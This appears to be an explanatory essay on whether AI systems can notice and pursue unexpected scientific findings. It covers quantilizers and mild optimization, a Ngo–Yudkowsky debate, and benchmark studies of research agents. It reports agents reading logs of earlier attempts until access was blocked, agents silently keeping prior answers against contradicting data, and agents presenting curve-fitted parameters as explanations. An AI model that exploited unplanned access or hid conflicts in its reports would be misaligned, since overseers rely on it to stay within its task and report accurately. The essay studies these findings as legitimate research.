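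### The cost of choosing actions by score

So far, the worst an action could do was waste time. But some actions may do great harm that the score doesn't reflect. Taylor's quantilizer addresses this problem, and the proof of its 1/q limit on expected harm is short.

Let γ(x) be the probability of action x under the base distribution, and c(x) the harm it does, which is never negative. Once a quantilizer has discarded everything outside the top fraction q, it has to multiply the remaining probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to one, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. If Q(x) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses x, then

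Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(x)c(x).

Suppose that one ordinary scientist in 10,000 would tamper with a balance to get a good reading. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 100, even if tampering gets the highest score, whereas a maximizer would then tamper every time. According to MIRI, quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

The guarantee is weaker when the base distribution is riskier. If ordinary work with a dangerous virus caused an accident once in every 1,000 experiments, the same quantilizer could cause one in every ten. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

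Prompting a model can also impose a strong selection without making this obvious. The AI safety researcher Ryan Carey points out that a model that generates human-like text can act as a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the chance that a person would have written the prompt. Suppose that one laboratory notebook in ten million opens with a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Asking the model to continue such a notebook then selects for a one-in-ten-million case, so the bound allows ten million times the ordinary harm. How to train a quantilizer deliberately is still an open problem, according to a comment in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

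A laboratory could instead carry out 1/q ordinary actions (100 if q is 0.01) without ranking them, and select only among the results. If the harms simply add up, the expected total is 100 times that of one ordinary action, which equals the upper limit on the quantilizer's expected harm. The quantilizer may cause much less harm than that, since a reasonable score would rank tampering low. The laboratory always bears the full expected harm, as well as the cost of the work.

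In return, taking 100 unranked actions gives 100 chances of a surprise, with no need to predict which action will produce it. If the quantilizer's score is unrelated to where surprises occur, its single action has the same probability p of producing one as any other action. When p is small, 100 unranked actions have nearly 100 times that chance. The quantilizer can match this only if its score picks out the productive actions, as the network did in the search that found halicin. That is much harder when nobody knows what the surprise will be.

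If the laboratory doesn't score actions, a faulty score can't steer it towards a harmful action. It still has to rank its results, and if anyone tampered with the balance, the result they produced may look the most impressive. But the laboratory ranks results only after it has acted, so a faulty ranking can only send it after a false lead.

### Selection at every step

A discovery also takes many actions after the first anomaly. If a quantilizer selects from the top fraction q at each of k steps, it can make each step up to 1/q times as likely as before. These probabilities multiply, so a particular sequence of steps can become up to (1/q)ᵏ times as likely.

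Suppose a serious accident requires six unusual choices in a row, including a skipped check and a disabled alarm, and ordinary scientists would make all six in one project out of a billion. If q is 0.1, the factor is 10⁶, so the accident could happen in one project out of 1,000, even though each choice came from the top tenth of what scientists do.

This only applies to harm that depends on the combination. If each step carries a separate risk, such as a spill, the total expected harm over six steps is still at most ten times the ordinary total. Whether the weak or the strong limit applies depends on how accidents happen in the field, which nobody knows well in advance for new research. MIRI mentions repeated decisions as one situation where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

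One remedy is to rank whole research plans and draw one from the top tenth, which keeps the factor at ten however long the plan is. But someone would have to write and rank the plans before the first result came in, and Fleming could not have planned in August 1928 for a mould he had not yet seen. Another remedy is to select from the top tenth at only a few steps and copy ordinary scientists at the rest. Selecting at two steps out of 20 gives a factor of 100 instead of 10²⁰.

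Copying without selection can also require many attempts for each success. If exploiting an anomaly takes six correct decisions, and ordinary scientists get each one right half the time, one attempt in 64 will succeed. That rate is tolerable if each attempt takes few resources. If they get each decision right only one time in ten, one attempt in a million will succeed, which is far too few for most laboratory work.

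If the laboratory can tell after each step whether it worked, it needs far fewer tries, an average of ten per step, or 60 in all. But it is then selecting repeatedly, and the effect compounds because each step starts from the winner of the one before. After six rounds it can reach a situation that unselected work would almost never produce, where an ordinary action may have unusual consequences. Choosing only among results avoids this compounding only if the laboratory chooses once, at the end, rather than using each choice to set up the next experiment.

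### The argument that breakthroughs are too rare

The quantilizer's bound limits benefits just as it limits harm. If an ordinary action has a one in a billion chance of leading to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, a quantilizer with q at 0.001 has at most a one in a million chance. *Mild optimization*, a wiki article on AI safety, raises this objection and adds that a quantilizer would avoid concentrating on a few outcomes that seem extremely good, in case a hidden flaw makes them extremely bad.

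The limit applies to each choice, but a research system can make many choices. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a million actions is about 63 per cent. The disagreement is therefore about how rare the decisive step is and how many attempts a system can make.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, discussed in a written conversation whether AI could do science without deep thought (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). Yudkowsky argued that if scientific reasoning were easy, modern "publication factories" would make much more real progress than they do. Universities produce huge numbers of papers that rearrange existing ideas, which he thought did not add up to much. On this view, a system that imitated average papers would be sampling from a distribution that contains very few breakthroughs.

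Yudkowsky described science as a mixture of some very shallow steps, many medium ones and a few very deep ones, all of them necessary. Suppose a breakthrough needs four separate ideas, and ordinary work produces each of them in one attempt out of 100. A laboratory that can recognise each idea on its own needs about 400 attempts. If the ideas are worthless until all four come together, it needs about 100 million. Penicillin was closer to the first case, because Fleming's broth visibly killed bacteria a decade before anyone could purify the penicillin in it.

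Ngo wondered whether insight might come from a kind of pattern-matching that has little to do with pursuing a goal. Yudkowsky replied that flashes of insight come to people who were "looking in nonrandom places", guided by intuitions trained by past success and failure. The history of accidental discoveries largely supports this. Fleming had spent years studying substances that dissolve bacteria, and Bell knew her charts very well.

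This argument is strong against sampling actions at random, but weaker against sampling from what good scientists do. Their habits already contain the results of that training, so a system that copies the habits gets those results too. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was probably right about people, but doubted that the same had to be true of AI, because evolution has done very little to adapt human brains to science.

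They also disagreed about how far tinkering can go. Ngo said that people could improve spears and ploughs by tinkering but would never get relativity that way. Yudkowsky thought that even steam engines had to wait for the mathematics of heat. Theory did help people build better engines, but Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines.

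Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that a system could be a skilled scientist by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but wrote, "I cannot absolutely rule it out". Such a system would have 600,000 shallow thoughts in the time of one deep one. It would match the deep thinker if just one of those did the same job as the deep thought, provided that something could recognise it. A recogniser that wrongly approved one bad idea in 1,000 would also produce about 600 false leads an hour. Checking those by thinking may be feasible, but no laboratory could test them all.

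Simulations provide some evidence that wide sampling can work. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, simulated researchers proposed models to explain data and compared them by how well they fitted. Populations of mostly researchers who proposed models at random searched all the possibilities and quickly found the true one. Populations dominated by researchers who preferred overly complex models rarely found it, although their results were more reproducible because they kept choosing the same wrong model. The simulation favours random search because the true model was on a list short enough to search completely, which a real laboratory doesn't have.

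### When recognition becomes optimization

A better recogniser changes what a laboratory does next, which moves the laboratory away from the base distribution. In the invented example, raising r from 0.2 to 0.8 has a mild effect, making the laboratory four times as likely to follow up a valuable anomaly. But if ordinary scientists would notice a certain anomaly only one time in a million, a perfect recogniser makes the follow-up a million times as likely, which looks like strong optimization by the usual definition.

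Most bacteriologists would not have noticed anything special about Fleming's plate, but many would have grown the mould in broth if a trusted colleague had told them it was making a drug. By that comparison, growing it was an ordinary response to unusual information. A practical way to test a recogniser's suggestion is to ask whether competent scientists would follow it after seeing the result and the recogniser's reasons. The test fails if the recogniser has learned to give persuasive reasons for bad ideas, which could easily happen if its training rewarded it whenever people followed its advice.

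The effect of persistence also compounds. If an ordinary scientist has a 90 per cent chance of continuing at each of 20 decision points, about 12 per cent of projects reach the end. A system that never gives up on a flagged anomaly finishes about eight times as many. This is still far from strong optimization, and the same increase applies to projects that pursue artefacts the recogniser has wrongly flagged.

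A weak recogniser also tends to overrate the best result of a large search. In the bell-curve example with a correlation of 0.5, the best of 10,000 candidates scores 3.85 but is worth only 1.93 on average, so half of its score is error. With a correlation of 0.8 and 100 candidates, only about a fifth is error. As the search gets larger, the winner becomes more valuable on average, but its score exaggerates that value by more. In most laboratories this would only be disappointing, but a drug company that believed the score might give patients a treatment that does very little.

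It is harder to say whether anyone can build an excellent recogniser without also building a powerful planner. In an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky on a closely related point, Ngo thought it plausible that an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals, because a system that learned mainly by making predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to get what they want.

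Yudkowsky replied that abilities overlap more than they seem to from the outside. Training a system to be very good at driving red cars also makes it able to drive blue ones. If Yudkowsky is right, a system that can identify which anomalies will matter in ten years may already have most of the abilities it needs to make ten-year plans.

Yudkowsky allowed for one possible exception, which was that a system with a wide memory and a deep search might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach without understanding mathematics deeply, if it only had to deliver a proof that a computer could check. Ngo also expected shallow methods to work in mathematics, as they had in the board game Go. Later AI successes in mathematics are therefore consistent with both views and do not settle the argument about science.

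Researchers can check some anomalies nearly as easily as a computer can check a proof. Florey needed eight mice and one day to learn that penicillin could save an infected animal. When each check takes so little time and effort, even a mediocre recogniser can be wrong hundreds of times and still be useful. Physicists had no quick test for whether a gravitational-wave detector was worth decades of work. To approve that project, a recogniser would have had to forecast what the detector might find and whether people could build it, which is much closer to planning than to recognising an anomaly.

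## Whether AI systems recognise and pursue the unexpected

In a thought experiment from 2026, an autonomous laboratory is trying to make bacteria produce as much of a useful chemical as possible. It designs plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry extra genes), puts them into the bacteria, measures the yield and uses the results to choose its next designs. After some months it has an excellent recipe. But one of the plasmids it rejected had made the bacteria produce a powerful new antibiotic. The antibiotic killed the bacteria, so the laboratory recorded a yield of zero and learned to avoid similar designs.

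The measurement was correct, but a yield of zero can have many causes. The plasmid may never have entered the bacteria, a gene may be broken, or the heater may have failed. The cloudiness of each culture, which shows roughly how many bacteria it contains, would have narrowed down the causes, because bacteria survive most failed designs. The laboratory would then have had to repeat the experiment to rule out a faulty heater, and check whether the fluid killed other bacteria. These steps are not difficult, but they don't raise the yield, so a system that ranks its actions by yield would not choose them.

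An AI-run laboratory that measures only yield cannot recognise an antibiotic. Optimizing for yield also makes it less likely to produce the antibiotic again, because it learns to avoid the plasmids that led to it. If the laboratory kept drawing designs from the distribution it started with, it would still make the antibiotic occasionally and somebody might eventually notice, but it would take far longer to find a good recipe.

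One remedy is for a laboratory to predict all its measurements and investigate whenever a prediction is badly wrong. Researchers have tried related ideas in data analysis and microscopy.

### Measuring surprise

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that receives a dataset but no research question. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, proposes a hypothesis about the data, writes code to test it and reads the result. The program then looks for hypotheses that the model rated likely before the test and unlikely after it, or the reverse.

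To measure this, the program prompts the model several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. The program represents the model's belief as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1. It starts from the flat curve Beta(1, 1), adding one to the first number for each yes and one to the second for each no. If the model answers yes 8 times out of 10 without the result, the belief before the test is Beta(9, 3), which has an average of 0.75. If it then answers yes once out of 10 with the result, the belief afterwards counts all 20 answers and is Beta(10, 12), with an average of about 0.45.

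The Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two curves, which the program measures with a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(θ) is the curve before the test and P(θ | result) the curve after it, then

Surprise = ∫ P(θ | result) ln [P(θ | result) / P(θ)] dθ.

In this example it comes to about 2.4. The program counts a result as surprising only if the average also crosses a threshold, normally 0.5. A change from 6 yes answers to 10 would raise the average from 0.58 to 0.77, but this would not count because the average was already above 0.5.

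The program uses these surprises to decide what to investigate next. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, and the model proposes each new one after reading the results along its branch. To choose a branch, the program calculates

s/N + C√(2 ln M / N),

where N is the number of visits to the branch, s the number of surprising results found there, M the number of visits to the branch it grew from, and C a constant. The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours branches the program has neglected. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is well known from programs that play Go.

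Limited to 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, the program found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Agarwal and colleagues also asked people with advanced degrees in science and engineering to judge hypotheses from four of the datasets. These judges were surprised by 67 per cent of the hypotheses that the program had counted as surprising (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 71).

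A simpler version of the program, which just asked the model whether a result was surprising, did much worse. People agreed with only 11 per cent of its choices. The model's answers about the hypothesis were evidently a better guide to what people found surprising than its direct judgements of surprise.

Surprise is only part of what makes an anomaly valuable. Agarwal and colleagues also tried versions that searched for results the model labelled interesting or useful. Searching for Bayesian surprise produced more surprising results, but people rated the results of all four versions about equally interesting (73 to 76 per cent) and about equally useful (78 to 80 per cent).

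The program is also vulnerable to artefacts. If somebody had entered one region's incomes in the wrong currency, the results would contradict the model's predictions, and the program would explore that part of the data further. Agarwal and colleagues had people check a sample of the experiments and the code, and about 98 per cent were valid, but neither check would catch a mistake in the data. The program works only on existing datasets, so it cannot repeat a doubtful measurement. Where artefacts greatly outnumber valuable anomalies, a laboratory that maximized surprise as hard as the imaginary laboratory maximized yield could spend most of its time investigating its own errors.

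### Checking observations against the literature

SciLink, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, starts from observations instead of hypotheses. In *Operationalizing Serendipity*, Yao, Samantray and colleagues (2025) explain that automated laboratories can miss discoveries because they are built to test particular hypotheses efficiently. SciLink is meant to examine everything in the data, including features unrelated to the original question.

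SciLink first uses specialised programs to measure a microscope image, for example by locating each atom. A language model turns the measurements into short claims that could be proved wrong, then turns each claim into a question, such as "Has anyone seen this defect in this material?" Another program searches published papers for the answer. SciLink scores each claim from 1, for textbook knowledge, to 5, for a finding that challenges established theory. It can then set up a computer simulation of the material or recommend the next measurement.

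Yao and colleagues demonstrated SciLink on three materials:

- **Molybdenum disulphide.** In an image of a sheet one molecule thick, SciLink found that missing sulphur atoms formed lines. It scored this 2, because others had reported it.
- **Graphene oxide.** It linked regions of high current in a disordered sheet to leftover oxygen or structural defects. An expert told it to consider ripples in the sheet, and it added a hypothesis about them. Both claims scored 3, for partly new.
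- **An organic semiconductor.** It separated the light from a thin film into three components, scored its claims 2, and proposed a finer scan of the brightest spots.

These were demonstrations of the method, and Yao and colleagues do not present them as discoveries. They note that a proper test would need a large amount of unpublished data.

The history of the cosmic microwave background suggests a problem with the novelty score. If Penzias and Wilson could have submitted their unexplained noise to such a system in 1964, a thorough search would have found the earlier measurements by Le Roux and Shmaonov. The system might then have given the noise a low score because others had already reported it. A score based on whether anyone had explained the observation would have been more useful than one based on whether anyone had published it.

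An artefact can look new if it comes from a fault peculiar to one microscope. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that SciLink sometimes overinterprets data, and they rely on experts to correct it. When they wrote, the search program also could not read figures, so it would have missed anything visible in a published image but not mentioned in the text, as was once the case with the arcs around clusters of galaxies.

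*Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find unexpected new uses for existing drugs in a large network of medical facts. The best models retrieved known answers well, but nearly all struggled to find surprising ones, even though the facts were already in the network.

### Noticing a conflict and keeping the old answer

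An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly runs code or an experiment, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested what agents do when someone has secretly altered the data. For each of 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They then ran the same agents on every version.

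In one run, the agent had to say which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing but still answered PECAM1.

Anthropic's Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data. When the evidence was missing, they reported in 35 per cent of runs that the data could not settle the question, but still gave the original answer in 84 per cent of those runs. When the evidence pointed to a different answer, they followed it in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent.

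Distrusting data that contradict well-established biology can be reasonable. The molecular biologists whom Dunbar studied also blamed the method first, but they said so and usually repeated the experiment. The agents could not collect new data, and the question forced them to choose an answer. When Zhang and Li added an option to say the data were insufficient, the agents gave the original answer less than half as often on the versions with missing evidence. However, in most runs where the agents kept the original answer despite reversed evidence, they never mentioned a conflict, so a scientist reading the report would not have learned that anything was odd.

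Prior knowledge seems to be much of the cause. In ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes so that the agents could not rely on prior knowledge of the genes. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. The agents could evidently analyse the data but often relied on prior knowledge instead. Claude Sonnet 5, which answered every original question correctly, followed the reversed evidence in 52 per cent of runs, compared with 72 per cent for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Eighteen questions are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern resembles Bell Burnell's view that knowing less astrophysics than Hewish helped her.

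Benchmarks usually grade such tests against the original answer key, which makes the problem worse. When Zhang and Li had language models grade the runs this way, the models nearly always gave higher marks to an agent that ignored the reversed evidence than to one that followed it. Training a recogniser with such a grader would teach it to overlook anomalies. The graders did much better when Zhang and Li told them to judge whether the answer followed from the data.

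### Repairing a fault without finding it

Agents might do better if they could run their own experiments and had no prior knowledge to mislead them. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated organisms. Each organism had 20 genes with invented names, three external signals and three visible traits. One hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, made it ill. The agents could raise, lower or block the activity of genes, switch on signals and observe the traits. They then had to name the fault and propose a treatment.

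Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly identified the fault in only 11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also cured all 20 and identified seven faults. A treatment can succeed without a correct diagnosis because changing one gene can make up for a fault in another. Judging the agents only by their cures would therefore have given the false impression that they understood the organisms.

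The agents usually had the evidence they needed. In 91 per cent of the relevant sessions across seven models, they ran at least one experiment that could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, but they diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30 per cent of those sessions. They ran a median of 16 further experiments after first seeing such evidence. Running more experiments than usual did not help.

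Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete records of earlier sessions to find out where their reasoning failed. When the records came with two possible causes and a prediction of every experiment's result under each one, the models chose the correct cause 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Without the predictions, this fell to between 51 and 74 per cent. The models could find the important result in a long record and use it to choose between the causes, but they were poor at working out what results each cause would produce.

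This fits Kuhn's view that an anomaly requires an expectation. The agent in the plasmid laboratory would need to expect a cloudy culture to recognise a clear one as odd. Programs like Norris's simulations of the radio sky could provide that expectation.

The models also did poorly when two causes predicted results too close together to tell apart. They identified these cases only 30 to 53 per cent of the time, and otherwise usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer. A system with both weaknesses would miss valuable anomalies and generate false leads.

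Agents that had both raised and lowered the faulty component identified it in 71 per cent of sessions, compared with 4 per cent for those that had changed it in only one direction. Testing both directions may not have caused the higher success rate, because an agent that already suspected the right gene would probably have tested it more thoroughly.

A larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), gives a bleaker picture. It analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight fields. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 per cent of the runs classified, though this figure does not show how much of the evidence they ignored. They revised a belief after a contrary result in only 26 per cent. Human scientists might not look much better by the first measure, since the molecular biologists left nearly six anomalies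 per meeting without a follow-up.

The models were also older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a language model classified the steps. The choice of software around the model made very little difference. Partial records of successful attempts did not help much on the harder tasks unless they were almost complete.

### Hidden laws and unexplained observations

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to test whether AI agents could make discoveries when they could not rely on what they had read. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. An agent called Albert explored them with simulated instruments. It used one model to propose hypotheses, another to choose which to test and a third to carry out the experiment, repeating the cycle for up to 24 hours.

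OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every relationship in a world about cause and effect, but GPT-5.5 missed one. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither found more than three of the five laws. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

These results count against the idea that language models can only repeat what they have read. However, they overstate the models' performance, because ARIA reported the best of three runs. An agent with a one-in-three chance of finding a law in a single run has about a 70 per cent chance of finding it at least once in three. ARIA also did not deduct points for wrong laws, so the score measures how many real effects an agent found without accounting for the false ones it accepted.

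Agents in early runs sometimes read the logs of previous attempts, until ARIA blocked access. They could exploit something the designers had not planned, at least when it helped with the assigned task.

Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with scientists to build *EurekaBench*, a set of 26 tasks in neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics and other fields. Each task gives an AI agent an anomaly, an observation that challenged experts' understanding. In one, several accepted models predict different power outputs for the same fusion reactor. The agent runs simulated experiments, then submits an explanation and a program that uses it to make predictions.

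Geng and colleagues tested the predictions on new data. They also prepared 306 questions about what a perfect explanation would reveal, and used two language models to judge how many of these insights followed from each submission. The models separately checked whether the explanation broke any basic scientific assumption.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insights supported | Tasks with a broken assumption, out of 26 |
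|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the human solutions, but their explanations revealed much less. Geng and colleagues conclude that the agents treated discovery as fitting the data. In a task about how animals search for food, for instance, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the simulation matched the target, then presented the adjusted values as the explanation.

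Even when the agents recognised something unexpected, they often did little to follow it up. In the fusion task, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that one effect might be a numerical artefact but didn't check, although it could have done so by lowering a single setting in the simulation. GPT 6 Astra observed how the plasma responded to changes in temperature and density but didn't investigate further. On other occasions, the agents did reject explanations that the evidence contradicted.

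The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the human solutions are the current state of research on each problem, whereas an agent had four hours and one graphics processor. Some of the insight questions also came from that research, so the human solutions were bound to answer many of them. However, experts who reviewed some of the agents' work thought the automatic judges had sometimes been too generous. A fusion scientist preferred Fable 5.1's submission to the others but compared it to the work of a master's student.

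On two problems, Geng and colleagues told Fable 5.1 that a good explanation should be useful for future research as well as accurate. This raised the contribution of insights to its overall score by 10.0 and 7.9 percentage points. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the agents interpreted their task rather than a lack of ability.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness in November 2026, when it gave recent models tasks from its own work. The models struggled to pick out the key findings.

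### Choosing experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI models on research into AI, using eight open-ended problems such as choosing better data for training a language model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. A separate agent wrote the code, and it was the same in every run so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a powerful processor.

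Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts from universities and leading companies, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. A model that took 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Among the best models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

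Agents could beat experts at choosing experiments but misdiagnosed simulated organisms. Newer models explain some of this contrast, since Opus 5.5 is more recent than any model in the study by Gogleva and colleagues. However, Zhang and Li tested Opus 5.5, and it followed the reversed evidence in only 59 per cent of runs.

The type of feedback probably matters too. In TasteVal, the model got a score for each solution it submitted, so it could keep whatever worked without knowing why. The agents that cured organisms without finding the fault had succeeded in much the same way. Jaffe and Sherburn say they deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. Many routine research decisions are like this, but the value of an unexplained anomaly usually isn't clear for months or years.

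TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. *TastyBench*, an earlier proposal for measuring research judgement, classifies choosing a problem and noticing that an anomaly is interesting as strategic taste, and designing experiments and interpreting their results as tactical taste. TasteVal measures only tactical taste. The plasmid laboratory could have done extremely well on it, because TasteVal rewards finding the best recipe in the fewest experiments.

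Tests that come closer to strategic judgement give weaker results. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a recent paper and proposed small experiments. Most of the experiments were sound, but they usually tested the paper or extended it in obvious ways, and few opened a new direction. Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the paper than two smaller models did. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human and 50 per cent for guessing.

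### Leaving the assigned goal

Fleming put aside his work on staphylococcus variants to study a mould. An agent that put aside its assigned task to study something unexpected would usually lose points in these tests.

| Test or system | Assigned goal | What happens to a valuable but unrelated finding |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDiscovery | Find surprising results | It counts if it reverses the model's opinion, whatever its value |
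| SciLink | Describe what is in the data | The system reports it if the analysis detects it |
| Zhang and Li | Answer a set question | It earns nothing |
| Gogleva and colleagues | Find and repair a fault | It earns nothing |
| ARIA | Find the hidden laws | It earns nothing |
| EurekaBench | Explain a given observation | It earns nothing unless it answers a prepared question |
| TasteVal | Raise a given score | It earns nothing and uses up the time allowed |

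Results on these tests, whether good or poor, therefore do not show whether agents would pursue a better problem. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could discover an effect nobody had thought of and get no credit for it on their benchmark.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem lies in how AI systems are used and trained, as well as how they are tested. People still choose the questions, and prefer ones with plenty of data and a clear numerical target. The systems also learn mainly from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and the practical knowledge that helps a scientist recognise an artefact. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ding and Li in which language models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them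 abandon a hypothesis.

A model trained on papers imitates what scientists publish more than what they do, which matters for conservative sampling. For example, it could learn from Röntgen's paper how to show that X-rays exist, but not how someone first comes to notice a glowing screen. Laboratory notebooks and recordings of meetings would be a better source for the base distribution.

Bisht and colleagues also found that 12 leading models tended to propose similar hypotheses. They attribute this partly to the later stages of training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer what is familiar. If the finding holds, a million samples from such models offer far fewer than a million independent chances of a discovery.

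Bisht and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that strong prior beliefs must make a system discard anomalies. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern with fivefold symmetry in a crystal, which the accepted theory ruled out. He later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. They think a statistical model would probably have rejected the pattern because it contradicted the published literature. But a program like AutoDiscovery would give such a result a high score for the same reason, provided the model accepted the measurement. Strong expectations can help a system detect an anomaly if it compares them explicitly with the data, but they can hide the anomaly if it answers from memory.

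Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent the task of raising the yield in a simulated version of the plasmid laboratory. A few plasmids would make an antibiotic, and a faulty heater would kill a larger number of cultures. The researchers would record whether the agent reported the dead cultures, whether it repeated them, and how much time it spent on the heater. They would need to give human biologists the same task and budget to tell whether the agent's rate of recognition was low. *rTaste* proposes a related study in which agents and people divide a fixed budget among experiments they devised themselves.

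An agent does not have to change its goal to be useful in such a case. It could repeat the experiment once, report that the same plasmid had killed the bacteria twice, and go back to raising the yield. A person would then decide whether to start a new project. This would keep the agent's behaviour predictable and add only one routine experiment for each anomaly. But the number of discoveries would be limited by how many reports people had time to read. If the laboratory ran 10,000 cultures a week and reported 1 per cent of them, somebody would have to consider 100 anomalies a week, and the heater would probably have caused most of them.
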